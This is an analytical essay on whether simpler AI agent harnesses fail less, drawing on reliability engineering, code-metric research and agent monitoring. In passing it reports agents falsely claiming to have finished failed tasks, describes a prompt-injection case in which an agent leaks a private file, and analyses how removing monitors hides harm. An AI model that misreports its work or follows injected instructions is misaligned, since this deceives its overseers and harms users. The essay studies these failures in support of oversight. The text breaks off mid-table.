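# Does Architectural Simplicity Predict Fewer Failures in AI Agent Systems?

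## The claim, and what "simple" and "failure" mean

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a shell command or a web search, reads the result, and keeps calling tools until the task ends. The model itself only generates text. Everything else in the agent (prompts, tools, control loop, memory, permissions, checks) is the harness, which some papers call a scaffold. Developers write a harness themselves or build one from a framework, a reusable code base such as LangChain or AutoGen.

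*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest has a core of about 100 lines of Python, while the largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Many developers believe that an agent with little code and few parts is safer and fails less than one built on a large framework. This is plausible, but almost any evidence can seem to support it because "simple" and "fails less" each have several meanings.

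### The advocates' case

The best-known statement of the view is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post based on the company's work with dozens of customer teams. It reports that the most successful teams used simple, composable patterns rather than complex frameworks. In one such pattern, each model call works on the output of the previous call, and ordinary code checks the results between calls. The reasoning is mostly about debugging. A framework puts layers of abstraction between the developer and the text that the model receives and returns. In Anthropic's experience, wrong assumptions about those layers are a common source of customer error. Frameworks also make it tempting to add parts that the task does not need. The post therefore advises developers to start with direct calls to the model and add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes".

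This is a vendor's impression of its customers, and the post gives no count of failures with and without frameworks. Anthropic also recommends checks such as guardrails, extensive testing in a sandbox (a closed environment where mistakes do no damage) and, in some designs, a second model instance that screens requests while the first one answers them. It favors the second instance, even though it adds a part to the system, because this tends to work better than having one call do both jobs.

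Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, goes further. Zechner wrote Pi, a coding agent that starts with four tools. Its system prompt and tool definitions together take up fewer than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Pi has no built-in to-do list, because a list would add state for the model to track and so create "more opportunities for things to go wrong". It also has no sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts), because a user cannot see what they do. Zechner argues for simplicity as a means of control, because a developer who can see everything that enters the model's context can work out why the model did what it did.

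A third argument is that shorter code is easier to review. *Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) contrasts NanoClaw, Cohen's own assistant of about 3,000 lines, with its rival OpenClaw, which has roughly 400,000. A competent developer can read NanoClaw in an afternoon, but Cohen writes that nobody has reviewed OpenClaw. An attacker can also reach code for features that the owner never uses. Computer security has a similar old principle, called economy of mechanism. But on this argument, short code has fewer vulnerabilities only if somebody competent reads it.

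PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the project page for the harness with the 100-line core, makes a weaker claim. It asks what would happen if an agent were 100 times simpler "and still worked nearly as well". A claim of nearly equal performance with much less code is much easier to defend than a claim of fewer failures.

The usual contrast between small code and big frameworks also fits the leading products poorly. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied imports a general-purpose agent framework at runtime. The large ones are large because their developers wrote a lot of their own code.

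### One task in two harnesses

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains OpenAI's harness using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

In mini-SWE-agent, the code starts a list with two messages, one giving general instructions and the other the task. It checks its limits and sends the whole list to the model. The model replies with a shell command, such as one that prints the README. The harness runs the command as a fresh process, appends the output to the list, and sends the list again. A later command writes the diagram into the file, and a final one signals that the work is done, which stops the loop. The shell is the only tool, and nothing trims the list as it grows. The limits cap the number of steps, the cost, the running time, and the number of malformed replies in a row.

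Codex runs the same loop but assembles much more before the first model call. It starts with instructions for the particular model, then lists the available tools: a shell, a planning tool, web search, and whatever the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside tools into agents. It then adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the user's standing instructions from several sources, the current directory, and finally the request for the diagram.

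The model's first reply asks for the contents of the README. Barbaste and colleagues describe four layers that can intervene before such a command takes effect:

- rules that allow a command, forbid it, or refer it to the user;
- hooks, which are outside programs that can block a step;
- a separate model session that reviews commands which would otherwise need the user's approval;
- a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

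The command's output goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model sends a message to the user instead of a tool call. If the conversation passes a length threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

The same two or three shell commands could finish the job in either harness. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the extra code in production systems serves safety, user experience, extensibility and, increasingly, client programs and network transport, and has little to do with completing tasks. A line count therefore includes both a voice interface and a sandbox, although removing one would have very different consequences from removing the other.

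Monitoring components are the parts that observe, log, check or block what the rest of the system does. Even the bare loop has a few, namely its caps. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four conditions that any harness must meet: a loop, a tool interface, active management of the model's context, and control of this kind. On a strict reading, mini-SWE-agent fails the context condition because it keeps everything. The looser usage, in which the harness is everything except the model, lets us compare the two systems.

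### What "simple" can mean

The figures below come from Barbaste and colleagues, except the number of tools Pi enables by default, which comes from Zechner. The line counts are meant only as orders of magnitude.

| Harness | Lines of code | Tools | Sub-agents | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | about 5,000 (core loop about 100) | 1 | none | optional |
| Pi | 80,000–110,000 | 7, of which 4 on by default | through extensions | none, by design |
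| Claude Code | over 500,000 | 43 | yes | optional |
| Hermes | about 642,000 | 69 | yes | none of its own; can run in outside containers |
| Codex | about 1.1 million | 25–30 | yes | built in |

No single ordering from simple to complex fits all the columns. Hermes, a personal assistant that also writes code, has more tools than Codex but about half as much code. An earlier edition of the study suggested that the largest harnesses were the ones with sandboxes, but Barbaste and colleagues withdrew the idea, partly because of Hermes.

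**Lines of code** depend on which code is counted, even though they look like the most objective measure. The "100-line agent" has a 100-line core, but its full source tree is about 5,000 lines and relies on LiteLLM, an outside library that communicates with model providers. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, Grootendorst (2026) compares four harnesses with and without their plugins and is unsure whether it is fair to count the plugins.

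Cyclomatic complexity measures **branching** by counting the independent paths through a piece of code, which is roughly the number of branch points plus one. A function with three "if" statements scores four. In an agent, though, a developer can move branches out of the code and into the prompt. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a simplified prompt from the coding tool gpt-pilot that tells the model what to do if there are syntax errors, if tests fail, and if the logic is right but the style is poor. A tool that reads only code counts none of these three branches. The paper also compares two components with almost the same amount of code, and the one with far more prompt logic needed three times as many bug-fix commits. A single pair proves little, but it illustrates what a code metric can miss.

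**Coupling** is the number of other parts that a piece of code calls or otherwise depends on. Even very short code can have high coupling if every line calls a different part.

The **number of model calls** doesn't always track length either. A component of the MetaGPT framework that Xu and colleagues examined has 439 lines and calls the model from 12 different places. The mini-SWE-agent loop calls it from one place, but a long task may repeat that call hundreds of times, so the number of call sites in the code doesn't determine how many calls a run makes.

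The **number of agents** has a similar problem. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Claude Code can delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Pi has no sub-agent tool, but Zechner regularly has it start another copy of itself through the shell to review code. An agent with an unrestricted shell can do most of what the missing features would have done.

**Dependencies** are other people's code. NanoClaw relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around Claude Code, so the 3,000 lines its owner can read in an afternoon are a small part of what runs. For safety, the size that matters is that of the trusted base, which is all the code that must work correctly for a safety or security property to hold, whoever wrote it.

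The last measure is **permissions granted**, and Pi is among the least restrained systems in the table. It can read any file and run any command with the user's own rights, without asking for approval. Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code, the safeguards in other products are "mostly security theater", and that a user who is uncomfortable with that should put the whole agent in a container. His point about weak safeguards has some merit. The *Handbook* draws a related distinction between an instruction in a project file, which is only a preference, and a permission rule or an operating-system sandbox, which constrains the agent whatever the model produces. But the container Zechner recommends is an additional part that Pi's line count leaves out.

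### What counts as a failure

A **defect** is a mistake in the code. Bolin gives an example from Codex. When the team first added support for MCP, the harness listed the tools in an inconsistent order. This changed the start of the prompt, so the system could not reuse earlier computation, and model calls became slower and more expensive. The example fits the view of simplicity's advocates that extra features bring extra defects, though Bolin reports no other damage.

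A **failed task** is a wrong result in operation. It can happen without a defect in the harness, for example when the model chooses the wrong command, and the model may still report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing statements with the actual state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent claimed to have finished in 75.8% of failures. Model-based judges tended to accept the claim because they took confident closing language as evidence of completion.

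**Security vulnerabilities** can remain even when a task passes every visible test. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which insecure code passed its unit tests. These flaws are in the code the agents wrote, but the harness can also have flaws, such as a way for a stranger to send it commands. A small harness could do well on one kind of security and badly on the other.

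A **harmful action** is a separate kind of failure. For example, an agent might follow a hidden instruction on a web page to send a private file to a stranger, then complete the user's task correctly. The harness would have run as its developer wrote it, and a benchmark would score the run as a success.

Another kind of failure is **harm nobody notices**. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system in continuous use, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. People looking at the output caught about 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and checks kept passing through most incidents. The percentage comes from one system and may not hold for others. But any failure count includes only the failures that somebody or something detected, so removing a monitoring component may lower the number of recorded failures while the number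 of actual failures rises.

An added part can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which outside services sometimes returned wrong data without an error message. When agents were only warned about a suspect result, they still reported it in 64.4% of runs. A harness component that could withhold such results prevented wrong answers much more effectively. With faults in a quarter of cases, 3.3% of the guarded agent's answers were wrong, compared with about 24.6% without a guard, but it answered only 67% of the tasks. Whether the guarded agent fails more or less often than the unguarded one depends on whether a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one.

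### How many, how dense, how bad

Even for defects alone, "fewer" could mean a lower total or a lower defect density, the number per thousand lines. A hypothetical small harness might have 5,000 lines and 20 defects, and a large one 500,000 lines and 1,000 defects. The small harness has one-fiftieth as many defects but twice the defect density (4 against 2), so an advocate of simplicity and a sceptic could both cite accurate figures.

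Neither figure measures severity. One of the 20 defects may let an outsider run commands on the owner's computer, while most of the 1,000 only misplace text on the screen. Exposure also matters. Ordinary users encounter only the defects in code that runs, which favours counting only the active features. But an attacker can look for any defect within reach, which is why Cohen counts the dormant code too.

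### Confounding and partial correlation

Much of the evidence on software complexity is observational. Researchers measure many pieces of code, count the defects in each, and see which properties are correlated. These correlations can be due to confounding, where a third factor related to both properties makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. In software, the usually suspected confounder is size. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) made this problem central to research on code metrics.

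Eight invented modules show how it works.

| Module | Lines | Branch points | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 200 | 30 | 1 |
| D | 200 | 30 | 3 |
| E | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| F | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |
| G | 1,000 | 70 | 5 |
| H | 1,000 | 70 | 7 |

Across all eight modules, the correlation between branch points and defects is 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't show that branching causes defects, because among modules of similar length, the average number of defects is the same whatever the number of branch points. Short modules average two defects whether they have 10 branch points or 30, and long modules average six in both cases.

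Partial correlation puts a number on this. It measures how closely two quantities go together after removing what a third explains. With *b* for branch points, *d* for defects and *s* for size, the formula is

partial *r* = (*r*<sub>bd</sub> − *r*<sub>bs</sub> × *r*<sub>ds</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>bs</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>ds</sub>²)]

In the example, branch points and defects each correlate with size at about 0.894. Their product is 0.80, so the numerator is 0.80 − 0.80 and the partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation would be 1 if every short module with 10 branch points had one defect, every short module with 30 had three, and the long modules followed the same pattern with five and seven defects.

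Extra branches usually make a program longer, so controlling for length also removes any harm they do by adding length. A partial correlation of zero means that branching adds no information about defects beyond what length provides. It leaves open whether a shorter program would have fewer defects, which is the question most advocates of small harnesses care about.

Comparisons between agents have their own confounders, and the main one is the model. Mini-SWE-agent scored 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, according to its page. Claude Code's self-reported score from spring 2026 was 72.7%. These scores don't show the effect of harness size because they come from different models at different dates. Barbaste and colleagues removed such figures from their comparison table for this reason.

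### The claims inside the slogan

"Simple agents fail less" divides into at least six claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

1. A smaller harness contains fewer defects in total.
2. A smaller harness contains fewer defects per thousand lines. The invented harnesses above satisfy the first claim and violate this one.
3. Of two pieces of code of the same length, the one with less branching or coupling has fewer defects. Testing this requires size control.
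4. With the same model and the same tasks, an agent in a smaller harness completes at least as many tasks. The makers of mini-SWE-agent claim slightly less than this, and Zechner's benchmark runs are an attempt to show it.
5. A smaller code base has fewer or less severe security vulnerabilities, because people can review it. This depends on whether they do, and on how much of the trusted base lies outside the code they read.
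6. An agent with fewer parts takes fewer harmful actions and causes less unnoticed harm, even when the missing part is a monitoring component. Anthropic's advice does not go this far, and Cohen relies on containers as well as on short code. Zechner comes closest, with the argument that the usual permission checks protect so little that leaving them out costs almost nothing.

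## What reliability theory says about adding and removing parts

Reliability engineering predicts how often a system will fail from how often its components fail. It gives a good general reason to build agents with few parts, but also explains why airliners carry more engines than they need to stay in the air. Whether an extra part helps depends on what happens to the rest of the system when that part fails.

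### When every part must work

Take a system that works only if both of its parts work, the first with probability *r*<sub>1</sub> and the second with probability *r*<sub>2</sub>. If the failures are independent, meaning that trouble in one part doesn't change the odds for the other, the second part works in a fraction *r*<sub>2</sub> of the cases where the first one does. Both therefore work with probability *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>. Each further part that the system can't do without multiplies the result again:

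*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>n</sub>

In a series system, every part must work for the whole to work. If each part works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a system with five parts works about 95% of the time, and one with twenty parts works about 82% of the time. The chance of failure rises from about 5% to 18%, even though each part is as reliable as before.

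The rule applies only to parts that the system needs, such as a parser that handles every tool call. It usually doesn't apply to a voice interface that nobody has switched on. Grouping the same code into fewer modules doesn't make the system more reliable. Four functions that each work 99% of the time make one module that works 96% of the time, and five such modules make a system that works 82% of the time, the same as if the 20 functions were counted separately.

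The success rates of steps multiply in the same way as those of parts. Suppose a task takes 20 commands in a row, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds about 82% of the time, whether its loop has 100 lines of code or a million. Real agents often do better because the model can read an error message and try again.

### Backups and checks

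In a parallel system, one working part is enough, so the system fails only if every part fails. Here it is the failure probabilities that multiply:

*F* = (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *r*<sub>n</sub>)

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, gives the example of a component with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. The chance that two independent components both fail is 0.00000001, which is ten thousand times lower. The same arithmetic applies to checking work. If an agent gets 5% of its answers wrong and a checker catches 80% of those, 1% of the answers are wrong and uncaught.

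A component can be in series for one kind of failure and in parallel for another. Suppose a harness has five necessary parts, each 99% reliable, and its developer adds a permission check that must approve every command. If the check is also 99% reliable and its crashes stop the agent, the chance that everything runs falls from 95% to 94%. But a harmful command now takes effect only if the model issues it and the check lets it through. Removing the check would make the agent slightly better at finishing tasks and worse at avoiding harm.

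Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems in which either of two channels can shut down a nuclear reactor. They treat missed shutdowns and needless shutdowns as separate kinds of failure. The second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but adds a second possible source of needless shutdowns.

### Failures with a shared cause

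Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and they often aren't. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown into volcanic ash. Downer reports that the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. An identical backup computer shut down for the same reason within milliseconds.

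Building the parts differently helps less than one might expect. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a method in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions exposes errors. It depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby explain why separate work doesn't guarantee this: some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. For two fallible channels the chance of a joint failure is

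*P*(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the average failure probabilities and the last term measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult.

An invented case shows how large that term can be. One request in 100 is hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones, so each misses one request in 1,000 overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss one request in a million. Instead, both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many, even if they work separately on each hard request. The second reviewer still cuts the misses tenfold. This fits Littlewood and Rushby's reading of the evidence that diversity often helps, but that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

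The same caution applies to using a second model instance to screen requests, as Anthropic suggests. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they may well fail on the same inputs. A different kind of check, such as a test suite or an operating-system rule, shares fewer causes of failure with the model.

### Small protection mechanisms

Advocates of short code often appeal to economy of mechanism, the computer security principle of keeping a design as simple and small as possible. It is the first of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still gave computer security students the original pages.

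Saltzer and Schroeder thought this applied to any part of a system, but they had a special reason for stressing it in protection mechanisms. Normal use tends to reveal ordinary defects, but not defects that allow improper access, because normal users never attempt it. Finding those defects requires inspecting the software line by line, which is practical only if the software is small. Cohen's argument for short code is similar.

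The same list includes complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. A system with no protection mechanism has the smallest mechanism possible and violates this principle. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed.

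The reference monitor combines these ideas. James Anderson described it in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force as a component that sits between programs and the resources they request, and permits or refuses each access. It has to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The size requirement applies only to the monitor, so the rest of the system can be much larger.

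By this standard, a bare agent loop with an unrestricted shell has no reference monitor. Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools, so its mediation is incomplete. A large harness could come closer to the ideal than a small one if all its actions had to pass through one short, well-inspected piece of code that checks them.

Least privilege, also on the 1975 list, is the principle that every program should run with only the privileges its job needs. Removing privileges does make a system safer, because it limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit for misuse of a privilege. For example, an agent without the password to a production database doesn't need a monitor to stop it from deleting that database.

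### Simple parts that guard complex ones

Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits them gives the chance of running for time *t* without failure as

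*R* = *e*<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

where *C* is complexity, *E* is the effort spent on development and *k* is a constant. Three versions of a program bring some protection, but if they share one budget, each gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often.

The slides then give an exercise about a component with an average life of ten years. The percentages below follow from the formula, assuming that failures are independent and that voting and switching never fail.

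| Arrangement | Working after 1 year | Working after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 90% | 22% |
| Three versions that vote, full effort on each | 97% | 13% |
| Three versions that vote, one budget split three ways | 83% | under 0.1% |
| One component and a backup a tenth as complex, full effort on each | 99.9% | 89% |
| The same pair, one budget split equally | 99.6% | 75% |

Voting does badly over long periods because two of the three versions have to survive. The simple backup does well even on a split budget, but "working" then means only that the system still performs its essential function. In the slides' example, a driver who loses power steering can still steer, with more effort. The formula is an assumption, and the slides include no failure data to support it. The postulate that complexity causes bugs also needs testing against real code.

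Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the design with a sorting program. Developers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast, complicated one that they can't verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is always correct, however bad the fast routine is, and usually arrives sooner than it would from the slow routine alone.

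Checking an answer is harder when the output is a command to a machine. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks whether the system could recover from a command, not whether the command is right. It predicts the state that the command would lead to and rejects the command if the simple controller might be unable to recover from there. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. A coding agent can have similar protection if it works in a folder under version control. The harness can't check whether an edit is good, but it can keep all edits in that folder, where a developer can undo them. This doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

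Sha's conditions are demanding. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must be able to run in time. If an agent can edit its own permission file, the first condition doesn't hold.

"Simple" also has an unusual meaning in this work. The Boeing 777's backup flight controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha calls the controller simple because engineers understand it so well. The relevant measure is residual complexity, the number of states that somebody still has to check. A formally verified program has a residual complexity of zero, however intricate its code. By that measure, the language model is the least simple component of any agent, and cutting the harness from a million lines to 100 doesn't make the model any simpler.

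Littlewood and Rushby gave a more rigorous mathematical treatment of pairing a complex part with a simple one. They started with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. An assessor might believe that the secondary system was free of design faults, but couldn't plausibly believe this of the primary one.

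They call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that B is imperfect, meaning it has at least one fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would have shut down the reactor.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
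3. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B. It tells us nothing about whether today's demand is a hard one for A.
4. The two events are therefore independent once the two probabilities are known, and the chance of system failure is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The third step does not hold for two fallible channels, because the failure of one is a sign that the demand is hard. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires, so the bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. With plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*<sub>A</sub> and 1 in 100 for *p*<sub>B</sub>, the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. Half of that bound comes from the common faults, which no improvement to either channel would remove.

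Few monitoring components in agents could serve as B. A model that reads another model's actions and flags the bad ones will certainly miss some, and a single known fault disproves a claim of perfection. A short rule that blocks all network access is a better candidate, if the operating system enforcing it is sound. The mathematics therefore supports small, fixed restrictions more than a second model acting as a judge, although the judge may catch things that no fixed rule can describe.

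### When safeguards cause accidents

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding warnings and safeguards can't make some systems safe. In his theory, accidents are inevitable in a system that is both interactively complex, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways its designers didn't foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads faster than anyone can stop it. Each new safeguard adds to the complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

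Downer illustrates this with the example of a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is about 2.8%, of which 2.0 points come from explosions and 0.8 from both engines stopping. With four engines, it is about 3.9%, nearly all from explosions. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of every engine stopping but double the risk of an explosion. Boeing reached a similar conclusion for the 777, with very different probabilities, and gave it two engines.

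Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applies the argument to guards at nuclear sites and describes how efforts to improve security can backfire. Besides failures with a common cause, Sagan identified two effects that involve people, one of which is shirking, where each guard relaxes because others are on watch. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet its switches were apparently upside down.

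The other is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the safeguard. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, where a critical joint had two rubber seals. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold might impair the first seal. Managers who had favoured a delay changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold impaired both.

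Norman adds that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Users of agents can do the same by approving every permission request without reading it, or by switching the requests off.

These cases prove that safeguards can cause accidents, but not how often, because books rarely record the accidents that safeguards prevented. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, contends that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that had published Sagan's, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. *Beyond Normal Accidents* finds Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling but argues that there are other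 ways to make a system safer, many of which add no complexity. Removing an agent's unneeded permissions would be one of them.

Littlewood and Rushby favour monitors, but they describe two incidents in which a monitor was badly designed. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel in its other tanks, because a faulty computer couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the alarm depend on the state of the computers it was meant to check.

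On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a more reliable one with the same rule would have done the same thing.

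### A worked example: removing a monitor

The gains and losses from a monitor can be put in one calculation. All the figures here are illustrative.

An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 0.2% are harmful. A monitor blocks and logs 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Users report a quarter of the harmful actions that get through. The developer then removes the monitor to simplify the harness.

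| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 20 | 20 |
| Blocked and logged | 16 | 0 |
| Carried out | 4 | 20 |
| Reported by users | 1 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents (logged or reported) | 17 | 5 |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | about 100 | 0 |

Actions that cause real harm have risen from 4 to 20, while recorded incidents have fallen from 17 to 5. A developer who looked only at the incident count would conclude that the simpler agent was much safer.

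Removing the monitor lowers the number of recorded incidents whenever the monitor catches some harmful actions and users don't report all the harm that goes uncaught. Let *N* be the number of actions, *p* the share that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *q* the share of uncaught harmful actions that users report. The number of recorded incidents is *Np*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*] with the monitor and *Npq* without it. Removing the monitor therefore lowers the count by *Npd*(1 − *q*), which is 12 in this example.

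The effect depends on counting blocked attempts as incidents. If the developer counted only harm that users reported, the figure would rise from 1 to 5, correctly indicating that harm had increased. The table also includes only the harmful blocked actions, which somebody would have to separate from the false alarms. The raw log would hold about 116 blocked actions, only 16 of them harmful, and a developer tired of false alarms might see the disappearance of these entries as a further improvement.

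Whether the monitor is worth having depends on costs. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful action, *B* the cost of a wrongful block, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks. The monitor saves *NpdH* and costs *N*(1 − *p*)*fB*, so it pays if

*H* / *B* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*)

With these figures, the right-hand side is 0.00998 / 0.0016, or about 6.2. The monitor is worth adding if a harmful action is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful block. This is likely if the harmful action leaks a password and a block causes a minute's delay, but less likely if the harmful action gives a file a bad name and each block halts an overnight job.

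The threshold depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 0.02% of actions were harmful, a harmful action would have to do about 62 times as much damage as a wrongful block to justify the monitor. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would bring the threshold back to about six. A monitor might therefore be worth adding to an agent that reads strangers' emails but not to one that formats text in a closed folder.

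This calculation leaves out failures of the monitor itself, which can crash, slow the agent down or contain a vulnerability. If those problems do as much harm over the 10,000 actions as 60 wrongful blocks, the threshold rises from about six to about ten. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for the risk of a monitored system also has one term for missed failures and another for false alarms. It adds to each an allowance for mechanisms that the monitor shares with what it watches.

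Suppose users trust the monitor and overcompensate by giving the agent riskier work. Since the monitor misses one harmful action in five, harmful attempts would have to become five times as common, rising from 0.2% to 1% of actions, before actual harms returned to 20. A smaller increase would cancel part of the monitor's benefit.

The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equally serious. A monitor that stops 16 of 20 harmful actions has an 80% catch rate whether the four it misses misplace files or delete databases. A developer deciding whether to remove a monitor therefore needs to know which harmful actions it catches as well as how many.

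## Code size and defects in ordinary software

Sha's reliability formula assumes that complex software has more bugs. The simplest measure of complexity is length, and since the 1970s researchers have compared the length of code with the defects found in it, usually across modules such as files or classes. In most of their data, longer modules have more defects in total but fewer per thousand lines, so whether short code looks better depends on the measure.

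### Three studies of telephone software

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, examined two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system. They randomly selected 140 new or changed modules from the first release and 246 from the second. These modules had 1,669 and 3,646 defects, respectively. They counted defects found in function and system tests as pre-release, and those found in tests at a customer's site or during the first year of operation as post-release.

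In the first release, 20% of the modules contained 60% of the defects found in testing but only 30% of the code, so length alone doesn't explain why they had so many defects. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of the results, length was a reasonable predictor of the number of defects in a module but a very poor predictor of its defect density. "Reasonable" is too strong, since the same summary reports only weak support for predicting pre-release defects from length.

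More surprisingly, modules with many defects before release had few after it. In the first release, 93% of the pre-release defects were in modules where nobody found a defect afterwards. In the second, 77% were.

Two replications contradicted this. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three telecommunications projects, written mostly in C. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, studied five successive releases of Ericsson software for mobile phone exchanges. Both found the same clustering as the original study, but modules with many defects before release also tended to have many afterwards. Galinac Grbac and colleagues set the three studies side by side:

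| Study | Release or project | Modules | Defects | Correlation between length and defects | Share of pre-release defects in modules with none later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 1 | 140 | 1,669 | not given | 93% |
| | 2 | 246 | 3,646 | not given | 77% |
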